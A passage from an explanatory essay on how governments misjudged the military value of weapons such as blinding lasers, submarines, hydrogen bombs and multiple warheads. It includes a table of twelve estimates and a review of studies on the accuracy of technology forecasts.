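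The low estimate of blinding lasers' military value therefore helped make the ban possible but was not its main cause. If armies had thought the lasers could win battles, they would probably have fought harder to keep them. As it was, public pressure and fear that the weapon would spread were enough to change American policy, and states that wanted to protect their other lasers joined because the ban was carefully worded.

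### Lasers since 1995

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and more than a hundred states have since joined. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be adapting some of the old blinding weapons, including the rifle-mounted laser, for use as dazzlers.

A laser that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. From 2006 American troops in Iraq used dazzlers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and some soldiers accidentally injured the eyes of people on their own side. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that a Russian ship had directed lasers at British military pilots. Neither Germany nor Britain reported that anyone had been permanently blinded.

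High-energy lasers have developed separately. They heat a drone or rocket until it fails, so the protocol does not prohibit them. Their reflected light can still injure eyes. Israel disclosed in 2025 that it had shot down drones with lasers in combat, and that December its defence ministry announced delivery of the first complete Iron Beam laser system.

No state is publicly confirmed to have used a laser weapon of the banned type in war, but some incidents before the ban are unclear. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, possibly because troops had deliberately aimed range-finders at people. In 1991 an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), the Red Cross called him one of the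 first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. His doctors found burns consistent with a laser, but the burns do not show whether the laser was a weapon or a range-finder.

American officials reportedly suspected that North Korea had aimed a ZM-87 at two American helicopters in 2003, after the ban. Nobody was hurt, and the suspicion was never publicly confirmed. The protocol allows states to build the banned weapons, so some may own them without having used them.

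Good compliance with the ban makes it harder to find out whether the low estimate of the lasers' military value in 1995 was correct. When the gas ban failed in 1915, armies learned what gas could do, how well masks worked and which uses nobody had expected. No army has learned this about blinding lasers. The record of non-use would look the same whether states obeyed the ban because the weapons were useless or gave up something valuable because they feared the stigma or wanted their rivals to give it up too.

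An invented example shows how little that record proves. Suppose an observer in 1995 thinks blinding lasers are equally likely to have low or high military value. He gives the ban a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years if their value is low and a 60 per cent chance if it is high. When the ban does last, the odds of low value rise from 1:1 to 90:60, so his confidence that the weapons are of little use rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, a much smaller change than evidence from one real battle could have produced.

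Armies are still interested in dazzlers, which shows that they value interfering with an enemy's sight, but it doesn't show how much more useful permanent blinding would be. The military value of blinding may also have changed since 1995, because many soldiers now watch the battlefield through cameras on drones, and a laser that hits a camera cannot injure the person looking at the screen.

### Weather as a weapon

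People often attribute another ban, the convention on environmental modification that opened for signature in May 1977, to the weapon's doubtful usefulness. In this case the United States had already tried the weapon. Between 1967 and 1972 its aircraft flew about 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Laos and neighbouring areas, in the hope that extra rain would turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Defense Department officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that rainfall might have increased by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. They could not verify this, because nobody knew how much rain would have fallen without the seeding.

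The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty in 1975. The final text prohibits the hostile use of techniques that change the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. The convention therefore covers steering hurricanes and causing earthquakes, which no state knew how to do, but still allows armies to clear fog from an airfield.

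Five years of wartime use in Vietnam had not settled whether cloud seeding worked. That doubt probably made the ban on it easier to accept, since neither superpower was giving up a proven weapon. But the secret programme had caused a scandal when the press exposed it, and the US Senate had called for a treaty in 1973. Each government may also have feared what the other would later learn to do. As with lasers, the low estimate of military value is consistent with the ban, but that doesn't show it was the main reason.

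## What did governments misjudge about submarines, hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads?

Submarines, hydrogen bombs and missiles with several warheads clearly worked, unlike cloud seeding, but governments and their advisers still misjudged them. Most navies expected submarines to attack warships, but the boats did far more harm to merchant shipping. In 1949, American scientists correctly forecast that a hydrogen bomb was probably feasible, but they dismissed the smaller kind that armed forces later wanted most. Twenty years after that forecast, American officials expected their lead in multiple warheads to last much longer than it did.

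### The submarine vote of 1899

The First Hague Peace Conference split evenly over Russia's proposal to ban submarine torpedo boats. Wehberg's *Limitation of Armaments* lists nine states in favour and nine against, with Russia abstaining. Of the nine in favour, only Greece, Persia, Siam and Bulgaria supported a ban without conditions. Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and Romania insisted on unanimity, so a single refusal was enough to release all five. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* gives ten votes in favour, perhaps because he counted Russia, which had earlier offered its vote on the same condition. The conference passed no resolution on submarines.

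A similar condition had not stopped most of the conference from signing the gas ban. Submarines were probably treated differently because delegates already knew which navies would want them. *Weapons of Warfare*, a newspaper comment from the time of the Boer War, contrasted the ban on gas with the freedom to use a boat that could sink the strongest ironclad in an instant.

Britain's vote is weak evidence of what its navy thought of submarines. Anderson's *“Jacky” Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference* quotes letters from January 1899 in which George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy, told the prime minister that the Russian agenda contained "absurdities & impossibilities in every line". Goschen also expected each power to try to make another look responsible when the conference collapsed. Voting yes on condition of unanimity suited this purpose well, because France was likely to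 refuse and could then be blamed.

### What navies expected before 1914

Goschen told Parliament in April 1900 that the submarine seemed to him "essentially a weapon for maritime Powers on the defensive" (Hansard, 1900). He saw no point in Britain building any, since one submarine could not fight another. The Admiralty nevertheless ordered five before the end of the year, partly to find out what they could do. In 1902 Argentina and Chile agreed to limit their fleets but left each other free to buy submarines for coastal defence. Their convention, which Wehberg reprints, mentions submarines alongside the armament of coastal forts.

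By 1914 submarines had become larger, and naval officers expected them to scout for the fleet and attack warships at sea. On 22 September 1914 a German submarine, U-9, sank three British cruisers in one morning and killed more than 1,400 men. This was roughly the kind of success officers had imagined. Germany started the war with under 30 submarines, fewer than Britain or France, which suggests that its navy had not planned a large campaign against trade.

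A few people foresaw such a campaign. Conan Doyle (1913), in *Great Britain and the Next War*, called for a Channel tunnel so that Britain could supply an army abroad even if enemy submarines blockaded its ports. In July 1914 he published "Danger!", a story in which a small country starves Britain into submission with eight submarines (BBC, *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war*).

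The magazine printed replies from naval experts, which *What Naval Experts Think* reproduces. Admiral Sir Compton Domvile found the story "most improbable". He argued that submarines could not stay at sea so long without a depot ship to refuel them, and that merchant ships could use western ports instead of the Thames. Another contributor took the danger to food supplies seriously and wanted Britain to at least double the land planted with wheat. The literary historian Peter Buitenhuis therefore exaggerated when he wrote that all seven experts scorned the story. He also reported that some of them doubted whether a civilised nation would fight this way.

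Admiral Fisher, Britain's naval delegate in 1899, had no such doubts. Hansard (1918) records members of Parliament asking whether he had warned the government in May 1914 that submarines had overturned traditional naval strategy and endangered trade. He had circulated a paper saying so, and Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, replied that he did not believe a civilised power would ever use submarines to sink merchant ships.

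Churchill's confidence made some sense under the law of naval war. A warship was supposed to stop a merchant ship, search it, and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine on the surface was vulnerable to even a small gun. It had no room for prisoners and no spare sailors to take a captured ship into port, so a submarine that obeyed the rules would be a poor weapon against trade. Fisher concluded from the same facts that a government at war would drop the rules, because a submarine could do little with a merchant ship except sink it. The sceptics were mostly right about the submarine itself, apart from Domvile's point about fuel, but they misjudged how a government would use it.

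### The war on merchant shipping

German submarines sank their first merchant ship, the *Glitra*, in October 1914, after letting the crew take to the boats. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and its submarines began sinking ships without warning. American protests, especially after the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, led Germany to restrict the attacks for a time. From February 1917 its submarines attacked all merchant shipping, a campaign that *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (1996) calls initially effective.

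Germany's decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 relied on a forecast by Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of its naval staff. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to seek peace within five months. From February to June they sank about 650,000 tons a month, with a peak of about 860,000 in April, but Britain kept fighting.

The German naval staff overvalued the submarine in 1917, after most governments had undervalued it as a weapon against trade before 1914. Holtzendorff predicted the sinkings well but underestimated how Britain would adapt. The navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys, which made them harder to find and more dangerous to attack. The government controlled food and shipping more tightly, and farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain. The campaign also helped bring the United States into the war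 in April 1917. By the end of the war, German submarines had sunk about 5,000 merchant ships, or roughly 12 million tons.

### Britain tries to abolish the submarine

At the Washington Conference in December 1921, Lord Lee, who was in charge of the British navy, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of its submarines if the other powers scrapped theirs. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Lee argued that the submarine was an offensive weapon, useful mainly for destroying merchant shipping. Albert Sarraut of France replied that it defended countries without large battle fleets, and that its misuse in the First World War was a reason to condemn the state responsible, not the submarine itself.

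Italy also called the submarine defensive and added that five naval powers could not settle a question that concerned so many other countries. Japan wanted stricter rules but considered submarines a cheap and effective weapon for an island nation.

The United States had supported abolishing submarines at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919. By 1921 its naval planners thought Japan the most likely enemy, and they wanted submarines to help hold American islands in the Pacific until the battle fleet could arrive. Some also distrusted Britain's motives. Captain H. H. Bemis wrote that the submarine threatened British naval supremacy, so Britain would be glad to see it outlawed. Captain F. H. Schofield had drafted a proposal for abolition, arguing that a ban would hardly change the relative strength of the world's navies, but his proposal attracted little support.

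On 24 December the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ended the discussion of abolishing submarines, calling it futile. The powers could not agree on a limit either. The United States had proposed 90,000 tons of submarines each for itself and Britain, and a French admiral called that the minimum for any navy that wanted a submarine force. France has taken most of the blame for the failure, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* points out that other powers also opposed abolition. The conference settled for rules on attacking merchant ships, but the treaty that contained them, along with the ban on gas, never took effect.

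The delegations at the 1921 Washington conference all knew what submarines had done in the First World War, so they disagreed mainly about which countries submarines would favor, and some misjudged their own interests. Japan depended on imports by sea, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost in the Second World War. The American delegation's advisers had stated in 1921 that their country would never wage unlimited submarine warfare, but the U.S. Navy ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

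### What the scientists said about the hydrogen bomb

The scientists who advised the American government on the hydrogen bomb considered from the start how it might be used against civilians. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Atomic bombs of the time released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which the committee called the "super", uses a fission bomb to make forms of hydrogen fuse.

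The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated the feasibility of the hydrogen bomb well. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but stressed that only a full test could show whether a design worked and that many tests might be necessary. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still found it impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible or economically sensible. A new design solved the main problem in 1951. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

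The committee unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because they thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. They considered it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce one within a decade. If the Soviets used one, they wrote, reprisals with the existing stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". One of the six, Lee DuBridge, endorsed the renunciation of biological weapons twenty years later.

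The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a state that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

People later disputed how permanent the majority meant its opposition to be. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority's statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. But he said the members had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

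The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged in a memorandum, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not settle the question on its own. President Truman decided in January 1950 to continue the work, largely because his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build the bomb too.

The hydrogen bomb improved on the best alternative, a large fission bomb, by less than its explosive power suggests. Two weeks after testing the first hydrogen device, the United States exploded a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and enough to wreck the centre of almost any city. The physicist Herbert York concluded in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically right to oppose the hydrogen bomb. He argued that if the Soviet Union had built one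 first, American fission bombs would have protected the United States while it caught up. His argument is persuasive for the early 1950s, though no war has tested it.

The committee was most clearly wrong about smaller hydrogen bombs. It saw "no chance" that they would be an economical alternative to fission weapons, and Fermi and Rabi thought a hydrogen bomb was an advantage only if it was at least 100 times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb. Within about a decade, designers had made hydrogen warheads light enough for long-range missiles. Warheads of this kind later made up most of the American and Soviet arsenals, and many were less powerful than the 500-kiloton fission bomb. The committee had discussed delivery by aircraft, ship and submarine but did not mention missiles.

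### The proposal to postpone the first test

Oppenheimer also led a panel of disarmament consultants that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, appointed in 1952. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research in the Second World War, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel argued that the United States should postpone the hydrogen bomb test planned for November and seek an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test such a bomb.

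Such an agreement would not have needed inspectors, because each side could detect a large explosion from a distance and neither could rely on an untested design. The panel also worried that Soviet scientists would learn from the radioactive debris of an American test. It thought an outgoing president should not commit his successor to such a step.

Senior officials rejected the idea in October. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, wanted to drop it at once. The United States was at war in Korea, and officials expected Soviet scientists to keep working regardless of what the United States did. Thousands of people were already working on the test in the Pacific. Officials who expected to get the weapon first were also reluctant to give up their lead in exchange for a promise from Stalin.

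The American lead was short. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. In March 1954 the United States tested a device that yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. In November 1955 the Soviet Union dropped a bomb of about 1.6 megatons from an aircraft. It used the same basic principle as the American weapons. This test came three years after the first American test and six years after the report that had doubted whether the Soviet Union would succeed within ten.

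Moscow probably would not have accepted a ban in 1952. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the proposal required little trust, because the United States could have resumed its preparations if Moscow refused or tested a bomb. Proposing the ban would probably have shortened the American lead by some months.

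### How long would the lead in multiple warheads last?

Once hydrogen warheads were light enough, one missile could carry several. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries its warheads on a final stage, or "bus", that has its own engine and guidance system. Above the atmosphere, the bus changes course between releases to send each warhead towards a different target.

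The United States first flew MIRVs in August 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970. Time's *Busload of Megatons* describes plans for 500 Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each. American officials valued MIRVs partly because several warheads could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. They also wanted to respond to the rapid growth of the Soviet missile force, and MIRVs let them add warheads without adding missiles.

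In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. MIRVs were the only new offensive strategic programme with funding during the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. Moscow had ignored American hints that the two sides might discuss a ban. Only the doubt about Soviet accuracy was a forecast of military value, and it proved badly wrong.

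The State Department favoured a ban, while the White House and the Pentagon opposed one, according to *Diverting the Arms Race*. In July 1969 a panel sent Kissinger a report on banning flight tests. According to the State Department's summary, the report addressed, among other questions, which related tests a ban would have to cover and how each side might evade it.

In the arms talks of April 1970, the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspections on Soviet territory. This would have stopped Soviet engineers before they had flown one. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up in testing. Each side rejected the other's proposal, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs.

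Many specialists believed that a ban on multiple warheads was feasible only until about 1970, before the United States had finished testing them and begun deployment. After that, satellites could count missiles but not the warheads on each one. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the chance for a ban had been permanently lost, but verification had become harder.

The Soviet Union began flight-testing MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from about 1975, roughly five years behind the United States at each stage. Its missiles were also larger. The biggest, the SS-18, eventually carried ten warheads, compared with three on a Minuteman III.

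This worried Washington because multiple warheads could let an attacker destroy more missiles than it used. If destroying a missile in its underground silo took two warheads, an attack on all 1,054 American land-based missiles would take 2,108. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use twice as many missiles as it destroyed. With ten per missile, it would need only 211 missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 SS-18s. Moscow still had no way to win a nuclear war, because American missiles on submarines would have survived to retaliate. But the advantage in land-based MIRVs had passed from the United States, which introduced them, to the Soviet Union.

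In 1974 some American officials still hoped to hold the Soviet Union to 360 land-based missiles with MIRVs. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* notes that the Soviets later deployed more than 1,000, a limit Washington had considered intolerable back then.

Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record as an arms negotiator. A 2016 article on the same website argues that the remark was not fully candid, because Kissinger and the other main participants knew that warhead numbers would rise steeply.

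That may be true, but officials who knew what would happen could still be wrong about when it would happen. In his explanation, Kissinger mentions his doubts about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and *Diverting the Arms Race* concludes that he and Nixon miscalculated the speed of the Soviet programme. Five years was a short lead for a weapon that would stay in service for decades. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

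## How often were the judgments wrong, and why?

Misjudging a weapon was common, though Kissinger was unusual in admitting that he had done so. The table below lists twelve estimates from the cases already described, and eight proved clearly too high or too low.

### Twelve estimates and how they turned out

Each row gives one estimate that a government, its officers or its advisers held at a known time. Most of these estimates come from explicit statements, but for gas shells in 1899 and the Soviet biological programme, the only evidence of what governments thought is what they signed or built.

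The verdict is "undervalued" or "overvalued" only if the estimate was far off. It is "about right" if experience roughly matched the estimate, and "untestable" if nothing has happened that could settle it. No war has tested hydrogen bombs or multiple warheads, but the estimates in those two rows included claims about cost or timing that could be checked against peacetime events.

| Weapon, date and judge | Estimate | What experience showed | Verdict |
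|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899, most Hague delegates | Easy to give up | Armies used more gas every year from 1915 to 1918 | Undervalued |
| Free balloons, 1899, Captain Crozier | Useless for bombing, because nobody could aim | Poor results as bombers in both world wars | About right |
| Submarines, before 1914, most navies | Useful mainly against warships | German boats sank about 12 million tons of merchant shipping | Undervalued |
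| Chlorine, April 1915, German command | An experiment, with no major breakthrough likely | It opened a four-mile gap that no reserves could exploit | Undervalued |
| Phosgene, December 1915, German army | No mask could stop it, so it would win the war | British troops already had protection | Overvalued |
| Submarines, 1917, Admiral Holtzendorff | Britain would seek peace within five months | Sinkings matched the forecast, but Britain fought on | Overvalued |
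| Bombing of cities, 1937, British planners | 600,000 dead in 60 days | About 13,000 dead in London in 68 days | Overvalued |
| Small hydrogen bombs, 1949, General Advisory Committee | "No chance" of an economical alternative to fission weapons | They later made up most of both superpowers' arsenals | Undervalued |
| Biological weapons, 1969, American officials | Little military use | No war between well-armed states has tested them | Untestable |
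| Multiple warheads, 1969–70, American officials | Soviet missiles would not threaten American ones for a long time | The Soviet Union deployed them about five years later, on larger missiles | Overvalued |
| Biological weapons, early 1970s, Soviet leaders | Worth a huge secret programme | The Soviet Union never used them in a major war | Untestable |
| Blinding lasers, 1995, Pentagon officials | No military requirement | No army fielded them in significant numbers | Untestable |

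Four estimates were too low, four were too high, one was about right and three are untestable. These counts don't give a rate of error, because the weapons were chosen for having caused a surprise or a dispute at a conference. Historians also write more about surprises than about estimates that turned out roughly right, so the table omits routine correct estimates, such as an army's expectation that a slightly better rifle would be slightly more useful.

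Others could also reasonably reach different verdicts on the same cases. On the first evening, chlorine was worth more than the German command had expected, but two days later troops with wet cloths were holding out against it, so a verdict on its lasting value might be "about right". For the hydrogen bomb, the table uses the committee's worst forecast and leaves out its good one about the large version. If the second row had recorded the civilian delegates' view of flying machines instead of Crozier's view of free balloons, its verdict would be "undervalued".

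All four estimates that were too low came before the weapon's first big success, and all four that were too high came after the weapon, or a closely related one, had done something impressive. For example, chlorine had broken a line at Ypres before the Germans put their hopes in phosgene, and two raids on London in 1917 had shocked the British air staff. Perhaps people find it hard to imagine a weapon's first success and then expect later ones to be just as large. Eight chosen cases can't establish this, and there are exceptions, such as the British government's alarm at Fulton's submarine in 1803, before it had sunk anything in war.

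Few of the eight errors were about whether the weapon would work. The forecasts for phosgene and for submarines in 1917 were wrong about how the enemy would adapt. The British planners misjudged how large the effect would be, the American officials misjudged how long their relative advantage would last, and the navies before 1914 overlooked a way the weapon could be used. Only the error about the small hydrogen bomb was mainly about what engineers could build. This matters when reading the research on forecasts, which has mostly tested whether a predicted technology appeared.

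### What researchers have measured

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the largest study of long-range military forecasts, and its results are encouraging. Kott and Perconti, both at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They drew 81 statements about ground warfare from five sources, including a magazine article, an Army project and a novel. Some statements, for example, predicted that tanks would fire laser-guided rounds or that swarms of armed drones would destroy many targets. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

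Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade and gave extra weight to the experts who knew the subject best. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The difference is probably not due to chance, although the strength of the statistical evidence depends on how one counts half-true forecasts.

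The category of weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because the sources disagreed. Of the nine statements in the category, two predict working laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and two others predict that neither kind of weapon will be available on ground or air platforms. At most one statement in each pair could come true.

Kott and Perconti graded the forecasts on whether each technology existed by 2020. A technology counted if someone in any advanced country had built a complete system and qualified it in tests, offered one for sale, or put one into service, even experimentally. They chose this standard because a weapon's effect shows only in a war and they wanted to separate technical progress from politics. That was sensible for people planning research budgets. But a forecaster in 1914 who predicted phosgene cylinders would have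 earned full marks, as would one in 1920 who predicted German bombers able to reach London. The 0.76 is therefore good evidence about the first of the five judgments but almost none about the other four.

Some of the forecasts were also easy. One of the 81 statements, from a 1996 report, is that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the U.S. Air Force had already received such a missile by the early 1990s. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* identifies this as a general weakness of such studies. Nobody can tell whether 0.76 reflects skill without knowing how well a layman or a simple extrapolation would have done on the same questions. The forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were too confident. Kott and Perconti removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made" so that the scientists could grade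 the statements.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported a much lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Only 14 per cent of the forecasts they examined for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 per cent of those for shorter periods. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the technology appeared between 2014 and 2026. If it appeared in 2010, the forecast would fail by this standard but succeed by Kott and Perconti's, which accepted anything in use by 2020.

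This explains part of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent, but probably not all of it. Fye and colleagues used a test that is more lenient towards technologies that arrive a few years late, and they found that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. The two studies also drew on different forecasts, and Fye and colleagues excluded those that looked more than 20 years ahead. Their most useful finding is that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. For a government in an arms race, the date can matter most, as it did for the American lead in multiple warheads.

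An older set of forecasts did worse than Kott and Perconti's, but with a similar split between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. They judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate overall, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's explanation that computers were already visibly getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing Albright's results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 per cent of their forecasts to come true. Their accuracy was respectable for such an ambitious list, but they appear to have been far too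 confident in it.

### The technologies nobody predicted

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that forecasters failed to predict, though they consider such failures as serious as false predictions. Another Army review, which did count them, shows how much they affect the results. In 1992 a National Research Council study called STAR21 forecast the technologies that would matter to the Army, mostly about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior Army scientists to sort 104 topics. The scientists gave STAR21 a C, judging about a quarter of the forecasts right and another quarter too optimistic. The study had missed just under a quarter of the topics entirely, and most of the rest were simply wrong.

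The worst misses were in computing and communications. STAR21 did not anticipate the World Wide Web, the wireless revolution or the spread of hand-held satellite navigation receivers, which soldiers soon came to depend on. Yet Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were most accurate in information technology. Both can be true because a set of mostly correct forecasts, like those made about sensors and networks in the 1990s, can still omit the most important developments in a fast-moving field.

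Doctors have made better forecasts in a much narrower field. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, report that 15 of 17 forecasts made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease were at least roughly right, though nobody had foreseen three other innovations. But forecasting slow progress correctly is much easier than predicting which breakthrough will arrive. The Alzheimer's panel gave each of its innovations less than a 50 per cent chance, so its forecasts could be rated accurate if little happened.

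There is less evidence about judgments of military value, and it is less encouraging. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Technical expertise helped little at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Military value is a kind of effect, and governments usually ask specialists to estimate it, so these findings are bad news for arms negotiators.

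*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) used sales to assess 40 technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* had named between 2001 and 2005 as coming breakthroughs. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Funk also found eight technologies above $10 billion that the magazine had not named, including smartphones and cloud computing. He chose those eight with hindsight, and a market is a poor model of a war. Many of the 40 did become products, but the editors were less successful at picking the ones that people would want on a large scale.

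None of these studies measured military value itself, so nobody knows reliably how often governments misjudge it. Together they suggest that a government can place some trust in a forecast that a weapon will exist within a few decades, less in the forecast date, and even less in a forecast of the weapon's military value.

### Missing companions

A weapon often achieves little without other equipment and an army that knows how to use it. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of the French ones had thicker armour and bigger guns, so a judgment based on guns and armour would have wrongly favoured France. Many French tanks had no radio, and the army had assigned a large share of them to support infantry. The German army concentrated its tanks in divisions with radios, motorised infantry and close air support.

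This mainly distorts estimates of how large a weapon's effect will be, and the error can go in either direction. A weapon that lacks the forces or equipment it depends on looks poor in its first battle, as chlorine did when no reserves followed it. A forecaster who assumes that this support will be ready overestimates the weapon. STAR21 correctly foresaw that networks would spread across the battlefield, but did not really anticipate that they would give people more information than they could handle. American planners of the 1990s did understand that equipment alone was not enough. *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Pentagon's leaders accepted that they would need a different kind of force to exploit new information technology, though building one takes a long time.

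A new technology can also give an old weapon a new use. Kott (2019) recalls in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew one in 1957. The scientists who dismissed small hydrogen bombs in 1949 had not considered missiles, which made a light warhead far more valuable than it would have been on a bomber.

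### The enemy's answer

Forecasters tend to imagine a new weapon in detail but give little thought to the defence against it. One reason is that the defence often comes from another field. Baldwin was describing a real problem when he said in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, because fighters had little chance of finding a raid in time. Studying bombers in 1932 would not have revealed the solution, which was radar. British engineers first detected an aircraft by radio waves in 1935, and by the summer of 1940 controllers were using a chain of radar stations to direct fighters to German formations. Heavy losses in daylight pushed the German air force towards bombing at night.

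Trends in a weapon's performance are not enough to judge its military value. Kott examined weapons that fire directly at their targets, from medieval bows to modern tanks, and measured the energy each could send at a target per unit of time and weight. That figure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years since. The trend is very steady and may well help engineers predict the guns of 2040. But doubling the figure did not double a weapon's military value, because armour improved over the same centuries and soldiers learned to dig trenches and spread out.

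People can also expect too much of countermeasures. Cheap and reasonably effective missile defence was among the four worst-rated of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. American officials wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that kept those defences small. Part of the expected value of multiple warheads therefore depended on Soviet defences that never grew as large as planners had feared.

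### The last war

Forecasters can misjudge a weapon by treating the enemy and landscape of a recent victory as typical. Such a victory is persuasive evidence, and often the only evidence from real fighting. *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), an opinion article in Defense News, reports that after American aircraft and precision weapons helped defeat Iraq quickly in 1991, some enthusiasts predicted that NATO air power would easily intimidate Serbian forces in Kosovo. The 1999 campaign took 78 days. Iraq had put much of its army in open desert, whereas Serbian units could hide in woods and villages. The article also cites political misjudgment, so the weapons forecast was only part of the error.

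This kind of reasoning distorts estimates of a weapon's effect, as it did when British planners relied on the raids of 1917. It distorts estimates of countermeasures even more, because the victims of a new weapon's first success are usually unprepared, while the next enemy has had years to study what happened to them.

### Service interests and secrecy

Officers and scientists often have a stake in the answer they give. The Royal Air Force became an independent service only in 1918, and its leaders defended that independence by arguing that bombing could decide a war. The British air staff also supplied the rate of 50 casualties per ton. A stake can bias an estimate without anyone lying, because people who have built careers on a weapon will find the worst raids on record more representative than others would. It can also make an estimate too low, as when admirals with the strongest battle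 fleet assessed the submarine.

The same pressure exists in research. Lyons and colleagues found signs of the participants' biases in STAR21 and warned that one strong personality could sway a committee. The Army scientists they interviewed said they did not need such forecasts to learn about their own fields, but found them useful for justifying programmes and budgets. Interests mostly distort estimates of how large a weapon's effect will be. They can also bias judgments of who gains more, because an officer may confuse what is good for his service with what is good for his country.

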